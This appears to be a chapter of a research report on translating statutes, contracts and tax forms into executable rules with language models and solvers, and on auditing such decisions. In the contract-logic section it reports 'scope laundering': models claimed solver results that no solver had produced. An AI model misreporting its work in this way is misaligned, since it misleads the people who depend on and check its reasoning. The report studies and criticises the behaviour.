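In the SARA tests, the solver did best with rules written by hand. Few statutes have such rules because writing them takes so long. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) puts the work at hours for each section of tax law, and the French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages that parliament keeps amending. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US federal Direct File system for tax returns cost $16 million and took more than two years to build.

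A language model could write the rules instead, as in the Aethis Eligibility Module and SOLAR. An agency would use the model once for each statute, then apply the resulting rules to every claim. Asking a model about each claim separately needs no such preparation, but the model might read "income" as gross pay in one case and take-home pay in another. A written rule applies the same reading to everyone, even if that reading is wrong, and a lawyer can examine the rule before the first claim arrives.

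### What a contract strictly implies

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested how well models translate contracts into logic. They started from ContractNLI, a public dataset built on 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement, P, with a statement about it, H. The team defined the right answer strictly:

- **Entailed:** it is impossible for P to be true and H false.
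- **Contradicted:** it is impossible for P and H both to be true.
- **Neutral:** anything else.

Lawyers usually read agreements more generously than a strict definition of entailment allows. One agreement lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Under the strict definition, the label is neutral for the statement that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose. When the team relabelled the examples using this definition, 71 entailments and 18 contradictions became neutral, and only 20 labels changed in other ways. The two annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, mostly over whether a passage entailed a statement or left it open.

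The paper's text gives 400 relabelled examples, but the totals in its table of labels add up to 500. Adding reworded statements that supply a missing assumption brought the dataset to 610. According to the paper, always answering "neutral" would be right 48 percent of the time, which fits 295 neutral examples out of 610. So 500 is probably the correct starting figure, with 110 additions that were all entailed or contradicted. If so, the dataset originally had 210 entailments, and the strict definition made about a third of them neutral.

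Five models answered using three methods. In the direct method, the model read the text and gave an answer. In the other two, it translated the passage and the statement into logic, then either worked out the answer from that logic or left that to a solver called Z3. Z3 looks for a possible situation in which the passage is true and the statement is false. If it finds one, the passage does not entail the statement. Unlike the Prolog programs in earlier sections, Z3 does not treat an unproven statement as false.

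| Model | Direct | Model reasons over the logic | Z3 | No usable program for Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

When Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama wrote the translations, Z3 did no better than a program that always answers "neutral". Many translations still failed to run after three rounds of repair, and each failure counted as a wrong answer. Others ran but added terms that were not in the contract. For a clause about returning materials on request, a model added permissions and surviving obligations, and Z3 reasoned correctly from that inaccurate translation.

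Claude is the only model for which logic made a large difference, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The paper reports an accuracy of 74.5 percent for Z3 with Claude, which implies errors in 25.5 percent of cases, but its breakdown of those errors adds up to 12 percent. If the breakdown is right, Z3 actually did better than Claude's own reasoning.

Models that reasoned over the logic themselves had been told to get the answer by running the solver. They often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" as if they had done so, but when the team ran Z3 on the same logic, the result was neutral. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent with Qwen. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent if we leave out the programs that never worked. These rates count only mismatches, so they miss guesses that happened to agree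 with Z3.

A reader of such an output sees a logical translation followed by what looks like the solver's result, and cannot tell that no solver ran. To prevent this, the software around the model should run the solver and take the result directly from it.

### Compiling commercial contracts

A system called DACL, short for Deterministic Autonomous Contract Language, works this way. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe how their company, Delos AI, uses it to calculate bills under more than 150 agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each clause that involves conditions or calculations into one of four types:

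- A **procedure** is a series of steps that can use the results of earlier steps.
- A **logical clause** is a list of conditions, which the engine checks in order until one holds.
- A **range clause** assigns a number to a bracket.
- A **pricing formula** does arithmetic.

Suppose a shipment of 0.6 tons travels 348 miles while diesel costs $4.15 a gallon. Under the logistics contract in the paper, a logical clause would put the shipment in Tier B, for loads between 0.5 and 0.75 tons. A range clause would set the fuel surcharge for that diesel price at 22 percent. The real rate per mile is confidential, but at $2 a mile the pricing formula would give 348 × 2 × 1.22 = $849.12.

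The engine rejects a range clause whose brackets overlap, and it warns about gaps between them. Another program then tests the translated clauses on invented inputs, and legal engineers compare the clauses with the contract. Each clause has a start and end date, so after an amendment the company has to translate only the clauses that changed. When a bill is due, a small model, GPT-5 mini, picks the relevant clauses and passes the facts to the engine, which does the calculation.

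Sójka and Kowalczyk tested the system on 400 invented events based on scenarios from real traffic, with 100 events for each of four contracts. The right answers came from a separate program that followed lawyers' readings of the contracts. For comparison, other models read the whole contract afresh for each event, and GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort did best among them.

| Contract | GPT-5.2 | DACL |
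|---|---|---|
| Health plan | 91% | 100% |
| Energy supply | 99% | 100% |
| Logistics | 46% | 98% |
| Municipal services | 95% | 100% |
| All | 82.8% | 99.5% |

Most of DACL's lead comes from the logistics contract, which has 76 possible branches and price brackets. Without it, GPT-5.2 would have scored 95 percent. In 71 percent of their errors, the direct models used the wrong value or condition, for example by charging a Tier B shipment at the Tier A rate. They rarely got the arithmetic wrong. Newer models have since replaced all of these models and may keep track of the branches better.

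DACL's two errors, both on the logistics contract, arose outside the engine. GPT-5 mini picked the wrong clause in one and left out some of the facts in the other.

DACL's developers ran this test on private contracts, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The test is also weak evidence of how well a model writes rules unaided, because legal engineers review the translated clauses before the company uses them. Sójka and Kowalczyk call that review mandatory, and they have not measured how often the translation step gets a clause wrong. DACL used about a tenth as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for the 400 events, but that comparison excludes the engineers' time.

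### Opposing agents and a solver

DACL does not handle vague standards such as "reasonable care", and criminal cases are full of disputed facts and judgments. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law in which language models argue both sides. Before any case arrives, language models translate the criminal code and official interpretations into constraints for Z3. The system tests the constraints on real cases and repairs them when the results differ widely from the actual judgments.

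In each case, a prosecution agent and a defence agent separately extract the facts about a suspect and propose articles of the code. Z3 discards the articles that do not fit the facts and finds the clause that sets the range of sentences. Another model, acting as the judge, then writes the verdict and proposes a sentence, using similar past cases as a guide.

On one large set of real cases, L4L was better than GPT-5.2 alone at avoiding articles that did not apply. Of the offence-specific articles it named, 81.0 percent were correct, compared with 70.7 percent for GPT-5.2. But it found only 77.1 percent of the articles that applied, while GPT-5.2 found 81.1 percent. Its proposed sentences were off by 8.3 months on average, hardly better than GPT-5.2's 8.8.

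Chen and colleagues also ran L4L without the solver. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of accuracy above, fell from 79.0 to 61.0 percent. GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5 percent. So splitting the work among several agents gave worse results than using a single model, and adding the solver more than made up the difference.

The solver, Z3, keeps a clause if the facts are compatible with it, even if they don't show that it is satisfied. For drug trafficking, the published procedure tries the harshest clause first and stops at the first compatible one. If nobody had weighed the drugs, any weight would be compatible with the file, so the harshest clause would apply unless the system filled the gap with a default value.

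Opposing agents can also make the same mistake. In the paper's example, the defendant and an accomplice hand over 10 grams of MDMA, but both agents record 6 grams. The error does no harm because both amounts are below the 20-gram threshold for a heavier sentence. If the real amount had been 24 grams and both agents had recorded 14, Z3 would have chosen the wrong range of sentences, and its proof would have shown no error.

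### Translating tax law into code

Tax law is a convenient test for automatic rule writing because people have already translated parts of it into code. An early attempt, *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), had language models write Catala, a French programming language for tax and benefit rules. Documentation and better prompts helped more of the programs compile, but the models had trouble with provisions whose meaning depends on context.

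Lorenzo and colleagues turned the published Catala code into a benchmark of 591 legal provisions, each paired with its hand-written translation. Heydari and Leowald report that GPT-4.1, given similar examples in the prompt, wrote syntactically valid code 88.8 percent of the time. Valid syntax means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The benchmark's other measures compare the generated code with the human version by wording, structure and data flow, without running the code on a case.

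A small difference in wording can matter a lot. In one example, the human version of a housing benefit rule applies an amount until the end of September 2023, while a model's version applies it until the end of December. The two extracts are otherwise the same, so the model's version would score well on similarity. But the agency could pay the old amount for three months too long, or, if the October amount is an exception of equal rank, Catala would stop with a conflict error.

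Han and colleagues test generated code on complete tax returns. They translate US tax forms and their instructions, which are much closer to a program than a statute is, into code. Each calculated box on a form becomes a small function. Software runs these functions on sample returns, and a model rewrites any function that gives a wrong value. The final test uses other returns, which accountants wrote independently.

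For the 2025 tax year, GPT-6 got 38 percent of returns completely right when it answered directly and 66 percent when it could search the web. The rules it wrote got 95 percent right before any repair and 100 percent after, so GPT-6 hardly needed the sample returns. Claude Opus 5.5 gained much more from the samples, rising from 52.5 to 85 percent, though it reached 95 percent with ordinary debugging.

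These comparisons may not all use the same returns. The paper reports 51 returns, but the 2025 percentages for direct answers fit a set of 50, and those for generated rules fit a set of 40. This could not account for all of the difference between 66 and 100 percent, but it makes the exact size of the lead uncertain.

### Checks on the generated rules

Suppose a model translates the rent statute but leaves out section 3, the exception for unfit homes, so that the program refuses every homeowner. An agency can look for such an error in several ways before it uses the rules.

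**Translating back.** A model can turn the rules back into prose for someone to compare with the statute, which should make the missing exception easy to see. Wang and colleagues mention recent work by Amrollahi and co-authors that uses a similar round trip to detect when a translation has changed the meaning. This method is likely to miss choices that don't show in the wording. If the code counts income before tax but calls it "income", the prose will also use "income" and will match the statute.

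**Expert test cases.** A lawyer who knows the statute would probably include a case like Ana's, and the program's refusal would reveal the missing section. But tests can find errors only in the parts of a program they reach. In Han and colleagues' study, the 51 returns for 2024 used 98.6 percent of the boxes but only 73.1 percent of the branches (alternative paths through the calculations), so a program could pass every test and still have errors in the others.

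A proof that two programs always agree can cover every branch. Han and colleagues had a model compare 50 randomly chosen boxes in the rules from Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program. The model proved that 43 gave the same value for every possible input and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were errors in the generated rules, and the seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers an amount of $400,000 instead of $200,000. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) similarly uses a hand-written tax program to derive test cases for generated programs, and most of the models it tested failed some of these cases. Both methods need a reference program, which most agencies lack.

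Test cases may also contain the same misreading of the law as the rules. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) therefore compared rules with practice, using 10,901 yearly statements by Korean companies about whether they counted as small or medium-sized. A provision printed after the main text of a decree let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. Adding this provision to Bae's hand-written rules raised their agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. Someone who had overlooked the provision when writing test cases would have approved the rules without it.

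Bae also had four language models write the rules. For three of them, a search method that supplied the relevant provisions seemed to help more when Bae graded the results against Bae's own reading than against the companies' statements. But records are also an imperfect standard, because they show what people did, which may not be what the law required. Spain's past decisions on electricity subsidies, for example, would have made the errors in BOSCO look correct.

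**Searching for contradictions.** A solver can check whether all the rules can be true together. As Heydari and Leowald suggest, it can also look for absurd results, such as a taxpayer who owes a negative amount. Neither check would find the missing section 3, because the rent statute is consistent without it.

A contradiction may also come from the statute itself, as it did for Leila, whose student loan ruled out the grant while her baby entitled her to it. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law that keeps revising its translation until the contradictions disappear. With Leila's statute, this could settle a legal question without anyone noticing. The system also revises its translation if the solver fails to find an expected violation, so finding the violation afterwards is no evidence that the translation is right.

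*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compares the formal rules that nine language models each wrote from the same ten provisions of EU law. A solver listed the combinations of facts on which two versions gave different answers, and a model turned some of these into short scenarios for a lawyer to decide. About half of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare gave different answers in at least one case. Pairs with closely matching structures did not differ in noticeably fewer cases than other pairs.

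Some disagreements came from mistakes, while others reflected a dispute about the law, as also happens between human programmers. For instance, the EU AI Act bans certain systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' versions exempted any such use by the police, and four exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired. Legal commentators also disagree about how to read that sentence.

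This method cannot find an error that the versions share. For example, if every model left out section 3, the versions would agree on Ana's refusal. This is a risk because models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. In one case, two models made the same mistake about when a contract term counts as "not individually negotiated".

**Showing a lawyer the smallest missing assumption.** When Z3 returns "neutral", it can find the smallest addition to the rules that would change the answer. Wang and colleagues propose showing this addition to a lawyer, though they have not tested the idea. One of their agreements covers all information, regardless of the "way or form" in which someone disclosed it. Strictly, this leaves open whether the agreement covers spoken information. The lawyer would only have to decide whether speaking is a way of disclosing something, without rereading the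 whole contract.

The method helps only when the solver reaches no definite answer. If a translation contains an invented obligation, the solver may reach a firm conclusion from it without generating a question for a lawyer. Similarly, without section 3, Ana's claim would fail outright under the rules, so no lawyer would receive a question about the state of her flat.

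## Handling vague terms and discretion

Even a rule base with a correct section 3 cannot decide Ana's claim on its own, because no rule in it defines "unfit to live in". In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why better drafting would not solve this. He argued that all general words have doubtful cases, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Hart called this open texture. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but people can reasonably disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Ana's damp flat without heating is a similarly doubtful case, somewhere between a flat without a roof, which is clearly unfit, and a newly renovated one, which is clearly fit.

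Some provisions leave much more to judgment than others. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco) describes the usual distinction between a rule, which states the conditions of compliance in advance, and a standard, which requires someone to judge the circumstances. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard. In the rent statute, the income limit is a rule and "unfit to live in" is a standard. The difference is one of degree, because even "owns a home" requires judgment when someone has inherited a tenth of a house.

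Legislators often deliberately use standards such as "reasonable" and "fair" to delegate discretion to the courts (Linna and Linna, 2025, *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*). A programmer who replaces such a term with a number may therefore be making a decision that legislators left to the courts.

### Where the solver stops

Suppose the inspector has visited Ana's flat and no tribunal has yet ruled on a similar one. The solver works through sections 1 and 2 as before and stops at section 3:

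Suppose a system must check that section 3 does not exempt a flat. It tries rule 3, which depends on whether the flat is unfit to live in. The known facts are that the flat has no heating, is damp and would be cheap to repair. No rule leads from these facts to "unfit" or "fit", so the system marks the question as open.

Result so far: grant if the flat is unfit, otherwise no grant
```

A system should record a missing fact differently from a question that remains open once all the facts are known. If an inspector was off sick and missed a visit, the agency needs the evidence that the visit would have supplied. If the agency already has all the facts, a second visit would change nothing, and someone needs to make a decision.

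The solver stops only because a programmer has marked the term as open. Otherwise it would refuse the claim, as it did when the inspector's finding was missing. The programmer can still write rules for the clear cases, for example that a flat is unfit if the fire service has ordered everyone out of the building. But someone has to decide where the clear cases end, which is also a legal judgment. Once a tribunal has ruled on a flat, its precedent may settle the next case with the same factors.

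### Four ways to continue

A designer has four main options for the point marked "OPEN".

| Design | What an auditor can check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| An official decides and gives reasons | Who decided, on which facts and on what stated grounds | Speed, and some consistency between officials |
| A fixed test replaces the term | Every step, by rerunning the program | Fair treatment of cases the test did not foresee |
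| The system reports the result under both readings | Whether the result depends on the term | A decision |
| A language model proposes a reading and a person accepts or changes it | The proposal, its sources and the person's changes | Some of the person's independence |

The first design works best if the official has to name the facts that mattered. A reviewer can compare Ana's case with the next one if the official writes "unfit because there is no heating, although repairs would be cheap", but not if the official writes only "unfit on inspection". Two officials may still disagree about the same flat, and the agency can measure how often by occasionally giving both the same file. It still has to decide each case. Linna and Linna point out that a judge, unlike a scholar, may not leave a legal question open, so when a system abstains, someone else has to answer.

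A fixed test might count a flat as unfit if its rooms cannot reach 18 degrees in winter. The test would treat every applicant the same, but it would also count a flat as fit if it reached 18.1 degrees and had a collapsed stair. It also matters who chose the number. In Chen and colleagues' system for Chinese criminal law, the threshold of 20 grams of MDMA comes from an official interpretation by the Supreme People's Court. The system also uses a language model to turn phrases such as "multiple transactions" into numerical conditions. If no court has set a figure, the model has to pick one, and a reader cannot tell the two kinds of number apart in the solver unless the trace names their source.

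English courts let an authority adopt a general policy for using its discretion, as long as it still listens to an applicant who has something new to say. Under that approach, 18 degrees could serve as a presumption, and an official could hear arguments for exceptions.

The third design runs the solver twice, once with the flat as unfit and once as fit. Ana's two results differ. If she earned 21,000 euros, both runs would refuse the grant, and nobody would need to decide whether the flat is unfit. This check takes little computation and is worth running before the other designs. It becomes unwieldy when a case has many open terms, since ten of them produce 1,024 combinations. It can also test rival descriptions of the facts. In Chen and colleagues' drug case, the prosecution agent labels the defendant an organiser and the defence agent labels him an intermediary. Running the sentencing rules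 under each label would show whether that dispute affects the sentence.

For the fourth design, *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (2025) describes a system that collects earlier cases on a vague concept and has a model summarise how courts have applied it. The summary explains the concept's basic meaning, gives examples of what does and doesn't fall under it, and suggests criteria for the judge's discretion. This could save Ana's official a day in the archive, but it would be less useful for a defect that no court has considered.

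In *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*, Hude proposes an approach based on Hart's work. Coded rules decide the easy cases, and a language model predicts the most likely outcome when the rules don't settle a case. Hude stresses that a prediction has no authority and nobody is accountable for it, so it can inform a decision but not replace one.

The main danger is that the official sees a single well-written reading and looks no further. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law had banned for depicting "sex acts". A plain yes or no hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case. An agency could instead have the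 model draft the best argument for "unfit" and the best for "fit", and leave the choice to the official.

### How language models apply vague standards

Models are hard to test on vague terms because there is often no agreed right answer. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with people's, or with its own answers when the same question is reworded.

Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and about 250 people to put numbers on 25 standards. The models' typical answers were mostly close to people's, but on most questions the models varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours. That is a common statutory period in American states, so the models may have repeated that rule instead of judging what is reasonable. The same could explain the largest gap, which was over how long the government may detain an immigrant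 before deportation. People's median answer was 10 days, while the models' was 90, the period that US law sets for carrying out a removal. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models were never wildly off, but this ninefold difference makes that hard to accept.

Those questions gave no details of a case, so uniform answers don't show that a model would ignore the condition of a particular flat. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) did vary the circumstances, repeating a negligence experiment with seven models. Participants rated on a 21-point scale how negligent someone was for not taking a precaution.

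| Change in the story | Rise in rating, people | Rise in rating, models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, instead of 10% | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| The precaution is cheap enough to be worth taking | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The models' judgments shifted in the same direction as people's and were also affected more by custom than by cost, but they shifted far too much. Similarly, a model might rank the defects of a flat as most people would but exaggerate how serious each one is.

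Older models were also unstable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on hard questions from real disputes. Even with randomness set as low as possible, the models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other when asked exactly the same question.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's answer. It used 138 scenarios about insurance cover, each worded nine ways, for example "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". Testing 15 models on every scenario gave 2,070 pairs of a model and a scenario, and the model answered all nine wordings the same way in only nine of those pairs. This is a harsh measure, because double negatives confuse people too, and most of the models were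 small or had little training beyond the basic stage. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

A model may answer consistently and still disagree with most people. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, while only 17 percent of people thought she was covered. Purushothama and colleagues also report on a later study by Petersen and co-authors, which found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still matched human judgments poorly. Newer models thus seem much more stable, but their answers still differ from people's.

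The most favourable results for models come from tasks with a known answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and had lawyers and models predict it from the rest. Lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and models 88 percent, and different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a standard to apply, and it always reached the intended answer. Judges who decided otherwise may have been using lawful discretion. In the contract study, accuracy fell to about 60 percent where the parties had agreed on something unusual. Those cases resemble the ones that would reach Ana's official, and there is no original wording behind "unfit to live in" for a model to recover.

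Following the correct legal steps is also weak evidence that a model judges cases well. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 reliably followed the steps of the European Court of Human Rights' doctrine, but its reasoning was shallow, and most of its correct predictions were for the more common outcome. A prompt written by experts made the reasoning fuller but did not make the predictions more accurate. Current models may do better. An agency can test this by rewording its own past cases and comparing the model's answers with its tribunals' decisions.

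### The objection that code freezes the law

Some legal scholars object to running law as code at all. Mireille Hildebrandt, in the essay *Code-Driven Law* (2020), argues that written law protects people partly because its words stay open to argument, so a new case can always bring out a new meaning. Code requires someone to settle the meaning before the first case arrives, which Hildebrandt describes as freezing the future.

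In the book *Digisprudence*, Laurence Diver adds that code applies a rule immediately, leaving people no time to read it, doubt it, argue about it or ignore it, as they can with a printed rule. Diver calls this "computational legalism" and argues that good design should preserve delay.

Suppose the agency adopts the 18-degree test and its online form has a box only for room temperature. The owner of a flat with a collapsed stair enters 19 degrees and is refused within a second. At a counter, she could have described the stair to a clerk, who might have relented, but the online file contains no record of her argument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that an interpretation becomes hard to reopen once tools and routines depend on it. Courts limit this risk by deciding no more than the case requires, whereas a coded rule applies to everyone at once.

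Defenders of explicit rule bases reply that offices applied fixed interpretations of vague terms long before they used computers. Clerks followed internal circulars and habits, and a claimant could hardly challenge habits she did not know about. If the rule base openly defines "unfit" as "below 18 degrees", she can challenge that definition, and if she wins, the agency has to change it for everyone. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a trustworthy system can leave room for discretion but should make interpretive choices explicit and auditable.

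The reply is convincing as long as the agency publishes its readings of vague terms, lets applicants raise points that the form does not list, and has to change the code when it loses an appeal. Spain's BOSCO program did not meet the first condition. The reply is weaker against Diver's point about delay, because an appeal comes after the refusal, when the rent is already due. The agency could restore some delay by telling applicants which reading it intends to use and waiting two weeks for objections before it refuses anyone. It would then give up some of the speed it bought the software for.

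### Principles that no rule mentions

Hart believed that when the rules give no clear answer, judges have discretion and make new law within limits. Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that the law also contains principles, which bind judges in hard cases. A rule either applies or does not, while a principle can be outweighed by another and still be law.

Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

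This is a problem for all four designs, because they take over only when the solver stops, and in such a case it doesn't stop. Suppose a tribunal has ruled that a flat without heating is unfit. Otto, a tenant with a low income, owns a sound flat and rips out its heating to get the grant. He meets every condition, so the solver awards it. Hude's system would not call its language model either, because the rules still determine the outcome, and Hude leaves principles to a later extension. An agency therefore needs a way for officials to halt a case that looks easy. It should also record how often they do so and against whom, because they could use this power against applicants they dislike.

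An explicit system can't calculate whether Otto's wrongdoing outweighs the wording of the statute, but it can record how an official weighed them:

```
Question     Does section 3 exempt Otto's flat?
For          The flat has no heating (inspection report)
             Principle: people may rely on the statute as written
Against      Otto removed the heating himself (plumber's statement)
             Principle: nobody may profit from their own wrong
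Decision     Not exempt
Ranking      The second principle prevails if the applicant
             caused the defect in order to qualify
Decided by   Appeals officer, with written reasons
```

A reviewer can check both facts, whether the courts recognise the two principles, and whether later decisions follow the ranking. The condition in the ranking means it would not count against an owner who broke her boiler by accident and can't afford a new one. The reviewer still has to judge whether the ranking is right. If the principles had weights of 0.7 and 0.4 instead, the reviewer could check the arithmetic, but no legal source would support the numbers.

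Hart thought more than one decision may be lawful, so a reviewer who follows him would ask whether the official stayed within the legal limits. Dworkin thought even hard cases usually have a right answer, so his reviewer would ask whether the official found it. Both reviewers need to see the arguments the official rejected, but an official who only has to justify the result has little reason to record them.

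## Keeping and checking the audit record

An official's reasons help a reviewer only if the agency has kept them until the appeal, along with everything else that went into the decision. Suppose the agency refuses Ana's claim in March and a tribunal hears her appeal in November. By then the agency has corrected a rule, installed new software and received a second inspection report. To find out why the agency refused the claim, an auditor needs the rules, software and evidence it used in March.

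### What the record has to contain

| Entry | Example from Ana's claim | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and their sources | Income 18,500 euros (payslips received 2 March) | Tell a wrong fact from a wrong rule |
| Rule version and date in force | Statute as in force on 1 March, rule base version 14 | Apply the law that governed the claim |
| Paragraph links | Rule 3 implements section 3 | Compare the rule with the law |
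| Human judgments | An official found the flat fit because repairs would be cheap | Question the official's grounds |
| Software version | Solver 2.1, plus the name and prompt of any language model that read the file | Get the same result again |
| Trace | Section 2 excludes her, section 3 does not exempt the flat | Find the step that went wrong |

The rule version needs two dates, because parliament can change the law and the agency can change its translation of the law. Suppose a programmer forgot section 3, the exception for unfit homes, and added it in May. If the auditor reruns Ana's claim on the current rules, the program may grant it, which wouldn't explain the refusal. The auditor has to run the March rules to see why she lost, and then the corrected rules on the same facts to see what she should have got. The newest law isn't always the right one to apply, since a transitional provision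 may keep an old version in force in some cases, as Bae found with Korean companies.

The trace should include intermediate results. Han and colleagues point out that an error in a large tax form spreads to every box that depends on it, so a wrong final amount does not show where the error began. The agency should also add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place. Otherwise an official could alter the file after a complaint arrives.

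### An auditor checks one decision

A hearing decision from California contains most of these entries. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026), a paper on checking agencies' explanations, reprints the decision. The case concerns CalFresh, the state's version of the federal food-assistance programme. In June 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that his CalFresh benefits would end on 31 July because his gross income was too high. He worked at the retailer Target and also received unemployment benefit. He testified that someone had told him the unemployment benefit would not count.

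An auditor can begin with the facts. The man earned $12 an hour, and based on what he had reported, the county expected him to work 14 hours a week. A payment report dated 11 June showed $900 of unemployment benefit every two weeks. The county multiplied two-week amounts by 2.167 to get monthly amounts, because a year has 26 two-week periods and 12 months.

```
Wages                  12 × 14 × 2 = 336    336 × 2.167 =   728.11
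Unemployment benefit                        900 × 2.167 = 1,950.30
Gross monthly income                                      2,678.41
```

The record should also identify the version of the rule. From October 2019 to September 2020, the income limit for one person was $1,354 a month, or $2,082 for households in a more generous category. His income was above both. The county's calculation summary gives the lower limit, while Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's walk-through of the case uses the higher one. The choice of limit makes no difference here, but it would decide the case for someone with an income of $1,500, so a record should state which limit applied and why.

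Without the unemployment benefit, the man's income was $728.11, well under either limit. But the decision cites paragraph 63-502.142 of the state's manual, which lists unemployment compensation as income, so his objection fails on the law regardless of what somebody told him.

The estimate of 14 hours is the only remaining human judgment. Under the manual, the county may count only income that it can reasonably expect him to receive. The auditor can test how much the result depends on the estimate. The unemployment benefit alone exceeds the lower limit, so his hours are irrelevant under that limit. Under the higher limit, he would qualify only if he worked less than about two and a half hours a week, and he agreed that his wages had not changed. The auditor can therefore confirm with simple arithmetic that the county was right.

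The decision does not identify what software, if any, the county used. That hardly matters for a calculation this short, but it would for a tax return with hundreds of boxes.

### Does the explanation fit the law?

The county's notice didn't give the man that reasoning. It said only that his income exceeded the limit for one person. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a system to check whether such notices justify the decisions they announce. OpenAI's o1, a language model, translates the state's manual into logical rules, each stored with its paragraph number, and then translates the notice's reasoning the same way. Software takes the facts from the hearing record. A solver checks whether the rules, facts, reasoning and outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules with their paragraph numbers.

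They tested it on 50 hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They created faulty notices by reversing the outcomes, producing reasoning such as "your income is above the limit, so we approve your claim". According to the figures for each category, the system judged 98 of the 100 versions correctly, with both errors in student cases, although the paper gives a total of 97.7 percent. It was worse at identifying the faulty paragraph, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 on income to 0.83 on citizenship.

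Reversed outcomes are an easy test because few agencies would send a notice that stated the wrong outcome. A notice is more likely to use last year's income limit or leave out the point that decided the case. The San Diego notice passes the check even though it does not mention unemployment benefit, the only thing in dispute. The same language model translates both the manual and the notice, so if it mistranslates a term the same way in both, the solver will find no conflict.

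Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that a failed check shows the justification is bad, though the decision may still be correct. The most practical use may be inside the agency, which could run the check before it sends a letter.

### Direct File and the Fact Graph

Unlike the San Diego file, a half-finished tax return is missing some answers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had to handle incomplete returns in Direct File, its free online tax filing program. In *The Future of Tax Filing*, Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026) describe the rule engine they and their colleagues used, the Fact Graph. Taxpayers enter some facts, and the rules derive others from them.

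One of their examples is the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. A child counts towards it only if the child lives with the taxpayer and is either under 19, a full-time student under 24, or disabled at any age. Suppose the taxpayer has entered only the child's age.

```
                  under 19     under 24 and student     disabled
Age 17:           yes      or  (yes and unknown)    or  unknown   =  yes
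Age 22:           no       or  (yes and unknown)    or  unknown   =  unknown
```

An "or" condition is met when any one of its parts is true, so the program does not ask whether the 17-year-old is a student. It still asks where the child lives. If the taxpayer corrects the birthday and the child is actually 22, the program goes back and asks whether the child is a student. A system with the closed-world assumption treats anything unproven as false, so it would have counted the 22-year-old as neither a student nor disabled and refused the credit.

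The Fact Graph recorded the rules better than the reasons behind them. Thomas and colleagues wanted a tool that showed tax experts which facts affect which others and let them attach notes on why the team had read a provision in a certain way. Direct File ended with only an early part of it built, a view of all the screens. Developers of government software told them in interviews that decisions were scattered across emails, spreadsheets and screenshots. The developers also found it easier to spot a wrong question than a missing one, so an omitted exception like section 3 could survive a review.

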